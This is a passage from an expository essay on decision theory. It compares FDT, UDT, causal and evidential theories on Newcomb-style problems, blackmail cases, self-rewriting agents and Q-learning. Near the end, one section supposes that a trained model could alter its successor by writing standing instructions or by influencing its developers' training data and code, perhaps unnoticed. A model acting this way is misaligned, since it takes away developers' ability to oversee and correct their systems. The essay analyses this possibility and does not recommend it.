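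A harder version replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. The predictor asks for the money if the digit is odd and would have paid out if it had been even. Once someone has computed the digit and found it odd, the world in which the agent collects $10,000 contradicts arithmetic, whereas with the coin that world was possible but didn't come about. Yet an agent who didn't know the digit would have valued the policy of paying at $4,950, as with the coin.

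### The rules of FDT and UDT

Two theories recommend paying the driver, refusing the blackmailer and paying on heads. Write *x* for what the agent has observed, *a* for an action, *u* for utility and E[u | …] for the expected utility given whatever follows the bar. In slightly simplified form, the rules are:

EDT: choose the *a* with the highest E[u | a, x]

CDT: choose the *a* with the highest E[u | do(a), x]

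FDT: choose the *a* with the highest E[u | do(F(x) = a)]

UDT: choose the policy π with the highest E₀[u | π], then do π(x)

F is the agent's decision procedure, treated as a mathematical function, and F(x) is its output given the observation *x*. E₀ is the agent's expectation before she observes anything.

EDT and CDT use the same rules as before, with the observation added. An FDT agent supposes that her procedure outputs *a* for input *x* wherever anybody runs it or accurately predicts it. She changes everything that depends on that output and holds the rest fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. They compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they must show the same answer.

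The observation also has a different role. In the rules for EDT and CDT, *x* is a fact that the agent takes for granted. In the rule for FDT, it only picks out which output she is setting. Take the transparent boxes, and suppose she sees both of them full. If her procedure's answer to a full box is to leave the $1,000, then the predictor has probably filled the box, and the sum is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

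If its answer is to take both, then the predictor has probably left the box empty, and the sum is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she leaves the $1,000. Her calculation used a 99% chance that the box is empty, though she can see and knows that it is full. She is using the calculation to decide how her procedure responds to full boxes, and that response affects how often she sees one.

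Wei Dai proposed UDT in a 2009 post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) quotes a short definition by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in which the agent does "whatever would have seemed wisest before". An agent following FDT as written above chooses a response to one observation, while a UDT agent chooses her responses to all observations together. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that their own preferred version of FDT also chooses whole policies, so the two theories are closer than this difference suggests. The UDT rule doesn't specify how to suppose that one has the policy π. An agent could treat her policy as evidence, or she could imagine setting it.

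The table gives the usual verdicts. UDT's entries assume that the agent imagines setting her policy.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma, exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works | Smoke | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
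| Transparent boxes, both full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| XOR blackmail, with the letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

No single problem in the table identifies an agent's theory. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is consistent with three theories, and refusing to pay in XOR blackmail is consistent with a different set of three. An agent that does both can't be following CDT or ordinary EDT, provided it cares only about the stated payoffs.

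### Which part of the graph each theory changes

The formulas hide how much the theories have in common. MacDermott and colleagues make this visible with mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the action, the prediction and the payoff. A mechanised graph adds, for each of these, a further node standing for whatever determines how it behaves. The extra node for the action is the agent's decision rule. Her rule determines what she does, and the predictor studies the same rule, so two chains of arrows run from it to the payoff:

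decision rule → action → payoff

decision rule → prediction → payoff

An evidential agent conditions on her action, which is evidence about her decision rule and therefore about the prediction, so she one-boxes. A causal agent intervenes on her action, which cuts its link to the rule, so she two-boxes. An FDT agent intervenes on the decision rule instead. Changing the rule affects the payoff through both her action and the prediction, so she one-boxes without using her action as evidence.

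In the transparent version, the agent sees the prediction before she acts. Evidential and causal agents both condition on what they see. Once they know the prediction, their action gives no further evidence about it, so the second chain no longer applies and they both take the extra $1,000. The FDT agent doesn't condition on what she sees, so both chains still apply. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it chooses a decision rule without conditioning on the current observation. Both parts of that definition matter. An agent who chose a rule but conditioned on seeing the full box would still take the extra $1,000.

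In XOR blackmail, whether the letter arrives depends on the termites and on the agent's rule, which are independent of each other. They become correlated only once she conditions on the letter. Similarly, the two switches for a staircase light are independent, but if you know how they are wired and can see that the light is on, you can infer the position of one from the other. An evidential agent conditions on the letter, so her choice becomes evidence about termites. An updateless agent doesn't, so in her calculation the probability of termites stays at 1% whatever rule she adopts. Updatelessness therefore corrects EDT here even if the agent still treats her policy as evidence.

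Whether an updateless agent cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma depends on which graph it uses. Two programs compiled from the same source code have the same rule. In a physical graph, the code is a common cause of both rules, so intervening on one program's rule doesn't change its twin's. An updateless causal agent uses this graph and defects, though it one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem. In a logical graph, changing the rule means changing how the code behaves wherever it runs, so the twin's rule changes too. FDT uses this graph and cooperates. On this account, FDT changes CDT in two ways, by making it updateless and by broadening the notion of what an agent's choice controls. One can accept either change without the other.

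MacDermott and colleagues also use the graphs to repair the transparent problem. Suppose the predictor forecasts whether the agent will take one box, and her rule is to take one box if she sees that the million is missing and both if she sees that it is there. She would falsify every forecast, so no accurate predictor could exist. The predictor can avoid this by forecasting how she would respond to a particular sight, such as two full boxes, because that depends on her rule and not on what she ends up seeing.

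### Accepting a certain loss

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one of his examples, a blackmailer who can predict your behaviour very reliably demands $1 to keep quiet about a secret that would ruin you. You are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. FDT advises refusing to pay, because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since you have already received the demand and can't choose not to have received it.

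An FDT agent doesn't always refuse to pay, though. In a version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the blackmailer demands $1,000 to withhold a secret whose release would cost the agent $1,000,000, and she acts only when she expects payment. A policy of paying costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $1,000,000 times the chance that she wrongly expects payment. The agent therefore refuses if that chance is below one in a thousand and pays if it is higher.

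In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill turns the complaint into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each action would bring should take the action with the highest payoff. In his example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take Right, and would have put nothing there if she had expected Left. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so no one will ever learn from the choice, but an agent following FDT would still take Left.

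This follows from the same calculation as in the other problems. Suppose the agent thinks burning to death is as bad as losing a trillion dollars. A policy of taking Left even when it holds a bomb has an expected cost of a trillionth of a dollar, because she will almost certainly find Left empty. A policy of taking Right costs $100. Right would be the better policy only if death were worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

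The case must specify what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw, because the answer depends on it, as one commenter on MacAskill's critique observed. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb, and the agent never burns. FDT recommends taking Left despite the bomb only if the predictor forecast the agent's response to a visible bomb. The 2026 post on commitment theory restates the problem in this form.

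Demski replies to MacAskill that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. Bomb includes one, since it gives the predictor's error rate, and on that account the agent who would take Left does better in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. UDT has the highest expected utility according to the probabilities that define the problem. In a comment under his post, Schwarz instead suggests comparing theories across a wide range of decision problems regardless of how the problems arose, and on that test selfish causal agents generally beat selfish FDT agents. Both calculate correctly, but they disagree about whether an agent should weigh how its situation arose. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

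One drawback of Guaranteed Payoffs is that it also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, which MacAskill accepts. He proposes applying CDT to everything one can evaluate, including characters and dispositions as well as acts. On this view, the right act in town is to keep the $1,000, even though the right disposition is to be someone who would pay. He thinks FDT conflates these two evaluations, and that if FDT is about which procedure to follow, it is a mistake to treat it as a rival to CDT. He expects the best procedure to code into an AI to be messier than any of these theories, and to depend on the world the AI will face and on its computing resources.

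The post on commitment theory concedes much to MacAskill. It suggests that we stop calling it rational to pay in town, and instead say that the agent who pays is keeping a very general commitment to always do what it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who made that commitment would act as FDT recommends, and we could explain her behavior without claiming that she controls the past. Much of the disagreement over the hitchhiker would then be about the word "rational". The post argues that MacAskill's proposal still falls short in the pi version of counterfactual mugging, because an agent who has learned the digit no longer gives any weight to the world where paying would have been rewarded, though this is a problem only for those who think she should pay.

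Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents reliably do better. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather live miserably than not at all. If he follows FDT, he therefore has children and is miserable, while a causal agent in his position has none and is content. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in that problem and not on which theory she follows, and they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. A causal agent could also get some of FDT's benefits by having different desires. Schwarz points out that someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse on ordinary causal grounds,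 and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone.

### Supposing that a fixed function had a different output

A more technical objection is probably more serious for anyone who wants to build or recognise an FDT agent. FDT compares what would happen if F(x) took different values. But F is a fixed function. If it outputs "one-box" for a given input, it does so by necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible and work out what else would be different. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and decision theorists often call them logical counterfactuals. Nobody has defined them in general. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

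In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. Schwarz observes that if FDT in fact one-boxes, then supposing that it two-boxes implies both that the box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. FDT therefore needs a weaker kind of supposition that changes the prediction and leaves the rest of arithmetic alone. It also needs a rule for how far the change spreads, including whether a procedure that gave a different answer to this problem would still give the same answers to other problems.

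The difficulty arises in practice with near copies. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, asks whether a different output from Claude Opus 4.6 would mean a different output from Claude Opus 4.7. The two models run different functions, and it's hard to see what could answer the question apart from how often their outputs agree. Even "the same function" may not be well defined. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. It computes a different function from ours if the minus sign means the same thing there, but the same function if the sign's meaning is also reversed. The physical facts about the machine don't determine which description is correct.

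Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's procedure. Suppose Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor only asks where people come from. MacAskill thinks FDT would most naturally treat this as a mere statistical correlation and take both boxes. If so, FDT one-boxes in far fewer Newcomb-like problems than its supporters suggest.

In defence, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures without knowing whether they are true, and that people are fairly good at noticing when somebody is predicting them. CDT, too, needs somebody to supply its causal graph. That comparison is only partly fair, because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, one could learn the causal graph by randomly assigning actions to similar agents in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. Nobody can say, even in principle, what experiment would reveal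 the logical graph. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing follows once we assume that the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. That seems right, but it doesn't help an agent who has to find out whether a particular predictor fits the assumption.

Demski's defence starts from UDT. For a single agent in a game with known probabilities, the best policy is well defined without any impossible suppositions. The calculations above for the hitchhiker, the termites and the coin needed only ordinary probabilities and a list of policies. Logical counterfactuals become necessary when the problem includes other agents or unproved mathematical facts, and Demski thinks other theories face difficulties there too. For example, an evidential agent that can prove what it is about to do has trouble conditioning on doing anything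 else.

### Whether updateless EDT is enough

The simplest response is to drop the logical graph and keep the updatelessness. An updateless evidential agent judges a policy by how well she would have expected to do, before making any observations, if she had learned that she had that policy. She one-boxes whether or not the boxes are transparent, cooperates with her twin, pays the driver and refuses the XOR blackmailer. She needs only statistics about how agents with various policies fare. MacDermott and colleagues judge this theory "probably an adequate substitute for FDT", both for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. As far as they can see, the two theories differ only in problems whose coherence philosophers doubt, such as the smoking lesion.

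Bentham's Bulldog sees this as a further problem for FDT, because the obvious way to give the theory content turns it into a rival, updateless evidential decision theory. If a predictor looks only for a gene that is common among two-boxers, an updateless evidential agent one-boxes, because having a one-boxing policy is evidence that she lacks the gene, whereas FDT is supposed to take both boxes. For the same reason, she again refuses to smoke in the smoking lesion case. But these cases separate the two theories only if the agent's policy is still evidence about the gene or the lesion after she has taken account of everything she knows about herself, and the tickle defence disputes that it is. When the predictor has read a program's code or run a copy of it, both theories recommend the same choice.

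Neither theory specifies which earlier point of view the agent should judge from. Most of these problems have a natural one, such as the moment before the coin toss. In the pi version of counterfactual mugging, however, paying is worth $4,950 to someone who knows the rules but not the digit, and is a loss to someone who knows both. The agent may never have been in the first position, since she could have learned the digit at school before she heard of the predictor.

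## An agent that can rewrite itself before the prediction

Parfit's hitchhiker, stranded in the desert, would gladly bind herself to pay, but people have few reliable ways of doing that. A program that can edit its own code can do it easily by replacing its decision procedure with one that will make the choices it wants to commit to.

Suppose a program that follows CDT learns on Monday that it will face Newcomb's two boxes on Wednesday. It can rewrite itself only on Monday. The predictor scans the program's code once, predicts its choice with 99% accuracy, and uses that prediction to decide whether to fill the opaque box.

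If she scans on Tuesday, she will read whatever code the program leaves in place on Monday. The rewrite affects what she puts in the box, so CDT now gives the same figures that EDT gave for the choice between the boxes, $990,000 for becoming a one-boxer and $11,000 for staying a two-boxer. The program therefore rewrites itself, and it would pay up to $979,000 to do so.

If the predictor scanned the program on Sunday, her forecast already exists by Monday and the rewrite can't affect it. Staying a two-boxer is then worth $1,000 more than becoming a one-boxer, however likely the box is to be full, just as taking both boxes is on Wednesday. The program therefore stays a two-boxer, and it would pay up to $1,000 to stop anyone from changing that. This holds even if her forecast took into account what the program would do to itself on Monday, because nothing that happens on Monday can alter the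 forecast.

### Son of CDT

Decision theorists call the resulting agent "Son of CDT". According to the *Son of CDT* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia, the successor one-boxes if the predictor examined it, and two-boxes if she examined the original CDT agent and worked out what successor it would write.

The general rule follows from the causal formula. Let π be the policy that the agent installs, *f* the predictor's forecast, and u(π, f) the utility of meeting that forecast with that policy. Installing π is worth

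U(π) = Σ P(f | do(π)) × u(π, f)

where the sum runs over the possible forecasts. If the rewrite influences the forecast, P(f | do(π)) depends on π, and a one-boxing policy gets credit for making a full box likely. If it doesn't, P(f | do(π)) is just P(f), and the usual dominance argument favours two-boxing. An agent that expects to meet many predictors can do this sum for each of them. Its successor will one-box only where the prediction is causally downstream of the rewrite.

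A prediction can come after the rewrite without being causally downstream of it. If a predictor makes her forecast on Tuesday from a copy of the code she took on Sunday, before Monday's rewrite, the successor will two-box. The successor therefore has to keep track of where each predictor got her information. Any successors it writes will care about the same Monday, which Arbital describes as having a "magical significance" for the whole line.

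A real successor might not know which version of its code a predictor had read. One-boxing gains it $979,000 with each predictor who read the new code and loses it $1,000 with each who read the old. If it has to treat all predictors alike, one-boxing is the better policy when more than about one predictor in 980 read the new code. A causal agent with poor information could easily write a successor whose choices in Newcomb's problem look like those of an agent that follows EDT or FDT.

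However, a causal agent wouldn't in general turn itself into an evidential one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering it two binding commitments, one to take a single box and one to give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. The first would take effect before the prediction, and the second before the cancer spreads. The agent would accept the first, because it makes a million dollars more likely, and reject the second, because not smoking does nothing for its health.

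The same split appears when an agent faces a copy of itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a program about to play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, with payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Before the copying, a causal agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent can then expect 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, each copy can still rewrite itself afterward, but neither does, because each now regards the other's code as something it can't affect, even though its goals haven't changed.

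### Blackmail with an old copy

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent would repair only part of its own decision theory. If they are right, people can't rely on a capable system to correct whatever they get wrong. They illustrate the part the agent would leave unrepaired with a case they call Retro Blackmail.

An AI system has become rich on the stock market. A researcher has a copy of its original source code and can use it to predict the system's behaviour perfectly. He could release a virus that would cost him and the system $150 million each, and set it up so that only a $100 million payment from the system would stop it. He hates risk, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this, and it can rewrite itself after he gets the code but before he decides.

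A firm policy of refusing to pay would keep the agent safe, since the researcher would foresee the refusal and not release the virus. But he makes his forecast from the agent's old code, and a causal agent treats what that code would do as independent of what it does now. If it expects the virus to arrive whatever it does, refusing costs $150 million and paying costs $100 million, so it keeps its policy of paying. In the extreme case, it would spend $49 million to prevent someone from installing the policy of refusing. The researcher foresees that it will pay, so he releases the virus.

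The system wouldn't have rewritten itself before the researcher got hold of the code either, because the original code already existed and he could have been working from that. Anyone who holds a version from before the first rewrite can therefore still exploit son of CDT. For an AI model, that could be a lot of people, since developers keep earlier versions and sometimes publish them.

### Evidential agents bind themselves before they look

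An evidential agent has no reason to rewrite itself before the ordinary Newcomb problem, because it will one-box on Wednesday whether the scan was on Sunday or on Tuesday. It does have a reason if it will see relevant evidence before it chooses.

Suppose that both boxes are transparent. On Monday, before it has looked, an evidential agent expects $990,010 if it will leave the $1,000 when it sees that the other box is full, and $11,000 if it will take both. It knows that on Wednesday, with a full box in view, it would take both, so on Monday it binds itself to leave the $1,000. It does this even if the predictor scanned it on Sunday, provided the predictor could foresee the rewrite, because binding itself is then evidence that the predictor filled the box. It would no longer want to bind itself once it had seen the contents. A causal agent loses interest earlier, as soon as it can no longer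 affect the prediction.

XOR blackmail works the same way. Before any letter arrives, an evidential agent would pay up to $990 to make itself refuse, but once it has the letter, it would rather pay the blackmailer.

A coin game from Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, gives an example without blackmail or visible money. The agent sees a fair coin land and then calls "Up" or "Down". A demon hears the call but doesn't see the coin, and tries to guess how it landed. The demon has also predicted the agent's policy almost perfectly. The agent's payoffs are:

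| Coin | Call | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, any sensible agent calls Up. After tails, an evidential agent reasons that if it calls Down, the demon has probably foreseen this, will infer tails from the call, and will guess correctly, for a payoff of 44. If it calls Up, the demon has probably foreseen that it calls Up either way and has to guess at random, for an average payoff of 34. So it calls Down. But this policy always reveals how the coin landed, so the agent never collects the 400 and averages 42, compared with 127 for an agent that always calls Up. Before the toss, an evidential agent would therefore give up as much as 85 to bind itself to call Up.

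### Why FDT's defenders call it stable

An FDT agent gains nothing by rewriting itself on Monday. It will one-box on Wednesday no matter who scanned it or when, because it supposes that if its output were different, the box would have been empty. The same goes for Retro Blackmail. The old copy is an instance of the agent's own procedure, so the agent treats its decision about rewriting as the copy's decision too, and it ends up refusing the blackmail. A UDT agent already acts on the policy that looked best in advance, so binding itself would achieve nothing more.

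Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is, as far as they know, "reflectively stable in fair problems", meaning that an agent that follows it and can change its theory will choose to keep it. Even after receiving a blackmail letter, it wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay.

The restriction to fair problems is essential. If a mind reader gives a million dollars to everyone who follows EDT, an FDT agent that can rewrite itself before the reading should become an evidential agent. That problem is plainly unfair, since it rewards a theory rather than an action, but other cases are harder to classify. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the FDT agent cannot escape it, while agents with other theories might. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair as well, though they have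 no general rule that classifies it as unfair.

Stability also depends on logical counterfactuals, the part of FDT that nobody has formalised. Soares and Fallenstein point out that choosing whole policies isn't enough. An agent that picks the best policy by causal intervention will refuse a blackmailer who studies its present code, but it still pays the one with the old copy. To refuse him, it has to suppose that the old code's output changes along with its own, which is a logical counterfactual. In UDT, stability also preserves mistakes. If the agent's starting beliefs were badly wrong about which predictors it would meet, it would go on following a policy suited to the wrong ones.

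### Two boxes for sale

Causal theorists can say that their agent in Newcomb's problem only misses out on money that was never available to it. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a causal agent gives money to someone else even though it could walk away.

In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and she and the buyer both believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer has no way of choosing at random that the seller can't foresee.

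Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted box 1 and box 2, and *p₀* its probability that she predicted no purchase. These add up to 1. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted box 1, and likewise for box 2, so

P(money in box 1) + P(money in box 2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

The total is at least 1, so at least one of the boxes has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. A causal agent therefore values some box at $1.50 or more and expects to make at least 50 cents by buying it. But whichever box it buys, the seller has probably foreseen the purchase and left that box empty. The chance of finding $3 is 25%, and the average result is

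0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidential agent does this second calculation from the start and buys nothing. The causal agent reaches the same conclusion as soon as it has paid, because it has then observed its own purchase. It can even foresee, before buying, that it will regret the purchase.

The seller doesn't have to predict very accurately. If she's right about the buyer's choice 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects it to leave. The buyer still values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but on average it finds only about 95 cents.

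### Paying to avoid one's own choice

In the version with an opt-out, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay her 20 cents to cancel the sale. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

On Monday, a causal agent knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday. It treats that purchase as an event to predict, as it would anyone else's, and expects to lose 25 cents, so it pays the 20 cents. It has now taken a certain loss that it could have avoided by refusing both offers. The two offers therefore form a Dutch book, a set of deals that together guarantee a loss. An evidential agent would also pay if it knew that it would be following CDT by Tuesday, so the problem is Tuesday's choice, not Monday's reasoning.

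If the buyer could rewrite itself on Monday, it would stop paying the 20 cents, since refusing both offers is better than opting out whatever the boxes contain. But the seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so the rewrite couldn't change their contents, and the successor would still buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the same result for "policy-CDT", a modified theory in which an agent follows the policy it would have committed to before its first decision. Policy-CDT's recommendation can also depend on an unrelated earlier decision. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. Policy-CDT recommends one-boxing only because the peppermint decision comes before the scan. Without that decision, the agent's first choice would come after the scan and it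 would take both boxes.

### How causal theorists reply

A seller who has read the source code of a deterministic program could probably predict its choice well enough, though some causal theorists doubt that anyone could predict a buyer that well. Tossing a coin would help the buyer, but CDT never recommends it over simply taking a box. At most, the agent is indifferent, when it values the two boxes equally. The seller could also announce that she will empty both boxes if she sees a coin. A language model samples its actions, which gives it some protection from a seller who doesn't know the random numbers. But if it bought one of the boxes more than two thirds of the time, she could fill only the other and still make a profit on average.

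Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, accepts that buying a box would be foolish but denies that CDT recommends it. On the version of CDT he prefers, an act must look best to the agent at the moment of choice, when the agent already has evidence about which way it is leaning. No option passes that test here. If the agent leans towards box 1, box 2 looks better, and if it leans towards buying nothing, both boxes look full. The rational agent therefore stays undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, she can only guess, and the buyer makes 50 cents on average, which is more than an evidential agent gets. If she can foresee it, nothing the buyer can do is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, in which case there is no loss to avoid. But he could understand someone who said that the norms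 of rationality give no answer here. Paying 20 cents on Monday seems acceptable to him if the agent knows it is inclined to blunder on Tuesday. His reply defends CDT, but it doesn't provide a causal rule that would lead a predictable machine to buy nothing.

Other theorists keep the causal probabilities and change how the agent weighs them. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, shows that a sufficiently risk-averse causal agent can take the safe option in a close relative of the Adversarial Offer, where that option is an envelope containing $40. In one of his examples, the agent squares the probability of getting a better outcome. In the Adversarial Offer, a 50% chance of $3 would then count as 25%, or 75 cents, and the agent would keep its dollar. But an agent confident of keeping its dollar should also be confident that both boxes are full, which makes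 buying attractive again. Solomon acknowledges the same limit in his envelope case. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a similar agent, which considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. This agent would refuse to buy and would still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

Another defence of the certain loss on Monday is that an agent controls only its present act. Schwarz's post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* develops this defence in response to Ahmed's case Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, the agent bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Schwarz's causal agent takes one box and bets that the predictor was right, for a likely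 total of $125, though it knows that taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong would have made $175. Schwarz answers that the agent should treat its later acts like another person's. Two prisoners who defect would both do better if both cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone. This describes people fairly well, but it is less accurate for a program that can rewrite itself, because on Monday such a program does control what it will do on Tuesday.

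### What a wish to change proves

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use, and that CDT fails because it tells agents to stop using it as soon as they can. The philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that CDT gives this advice, but think this kind of inconsistency over time can be rational.

An agent's wish to change its decision theory isn't enough to refute that theory, because any theory will recommend its own removal for a large enough reward. If a predictor rewards people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet and punishes everyone else, any agent that cares about the money should adopt that rule before the prediction. Showing that followers of another theory earn more in some problem isn't enough either. In Weatherson's coin game, a causal theory of Gallow's recommends always calling Up, and its followers average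 127 while EDT's average 42. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, EDT's followers would earn more, even though the prize is available only after heads and the theories disagree only about what to do after tails. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't consistently use their earnings in Newcomb's problem as an argument. He leaves open whether defenders of FDT can, since they do judge an act by the policy behind it.

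The more important question is what changes between the time when the agent would bind itself and the time when it would rather not be bound. In Newcomb's problem the predictor makes her scan, and in the transparent version the agent sees the money. A defender of either theory can say that this event changes the agent's situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday in the opt-out case. The agent learns nothing and loses no influence over the boxes. It values the same purchase differently only because on Tuesday the purchase is its present choice. This looks like a defect, at least in the standard version of CDT, which uses the beliefs an agent has before it starts to deliberate. Schwarz's version avoids this defect if the agent can be unpredictable.

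A designer doesn't have to settle all of this dispute. If predictors will read a machine's code after it is finished, causal theorists have their own reasons not to make it a two-boxer. They disagree with FDT's defenders about what the machine should do when the predictor made her prediction before it existed in its present form.

### When a trained system would act on the wish

The programs in these examples change their behaviour by editing a line of code. A trained model's choice to take both boxes would instead depend on a very large number of parameters, and the model may not know how to change them to become a one-boxer. It would more likely try to change its behaviour indirectly, by writing standing instructions for its later self or by influencing the data and code that its developers use to train a successor. This would succeed only if the later model followed the instructions or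 learned the intended lesson, and the developers approved the change or failed to notice it.

The model also needs a reason to rewrite itself. It has to reason about consequences in some general way, since a model that two-boxes out of habit has no theory that would give it a reason to change. It also has to expect predictors and care about what happens after the rewrite. A reward-seeker that cares only about its score on the present task gains nothing from a million dollars later. Unless the model acts early, training may change its policy before it chooses to.

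If a model did meet all these conditions, it would matter a great deal how other people got their information about it. Suppose a developer tests a causally reasoning model in simulated negotiations on Sunday and sends the results to a firm that will bargain with it on Wednesday. On Monday the model drafts the instructions it will bargain under, and a second firm asks to read them before making an offer. The model has a causal reason to include a commitment to deal fairly with the second firm but not with the first, even if Sunday's tests were good enough to reveal what it would write.

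## Q-learning in Newcomb's problem

Every training update slightly changes a model's policy, even if the model never considers rewriting itself. Whether those updates lead towards one-boxing or two-boxing depends partly on the learning algorithm and partly on what exactly the predictor predicts.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out the theory for value-based learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). These learners keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning is the best-known method of this kind. If the predictor knows the learner's policy but can't foresee its individual random choices, a Q-learner that keeps exploring can't settle on one-boxing, even though always one-boxing would earn it the most.

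### A car that other drivers know

Bell and colleagues start by imagining a company that wants its self-driving car to arrive quickly without crashing. Each morning the car randomly picks a careful or a more aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style it picked, so they treat it the same either way. On careful days the car's journeys are slightly longer but it crashes less, and the company reasonably concludes that careful driving is better.

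It then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars seldom take risks, so they cut in front of them and don't give way. Journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears. People have reportedly taken advantage of cautious autonomous cars in this way on real roads. Recommendation systems have a similar problem when users avoid a cat video they would enjoy because they expect the system to show them only cat videos for a week.

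The experiment correctly measured the value of a careful day to a car whose style nobody could foresee. It couldn't measure the cost of being known to be careful. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, can't represent that cost either, because in it the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues therefore define a Newcomblike decision process, in which both can also depend on the policy:

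next state: s′ = T(s, a, π)

reward: r = R(s, a, s′, π)

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action, π is the policy from which the agent drew that action, and T and R may involve chance. The environment can respond to the policy in any way. Game theory normally assumes that the other players respond as well as they can, which is doubtful for motorists dealing with rare crashes.

Newcomb's problem is a process of this kind with only one state. In the version Bell and colleagues use, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*.

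| | Box full (probability p) | Box empty (probability 1 − p) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Agent takes both boxes | 15 | 5 | 5 + 10p |

Taking both boxes earns 5 more for every value of *p*. The average reward of the policy as a whole is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

so always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. In the driving example, letting other cars cut in safely corresponds to two-boxing. It is the better thing to do on any given day, and it is expensive to be known for it.

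### From one box to two

When a Q-learner takes action *a* and receives reward *r*, it updates its estimate Q(a) as follows:

new Q(a) = (1 − α) × Q(a) + α × r

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. (The full rule adds a term for rewards in later states, which isn't needed when each round is a single separate choice.)

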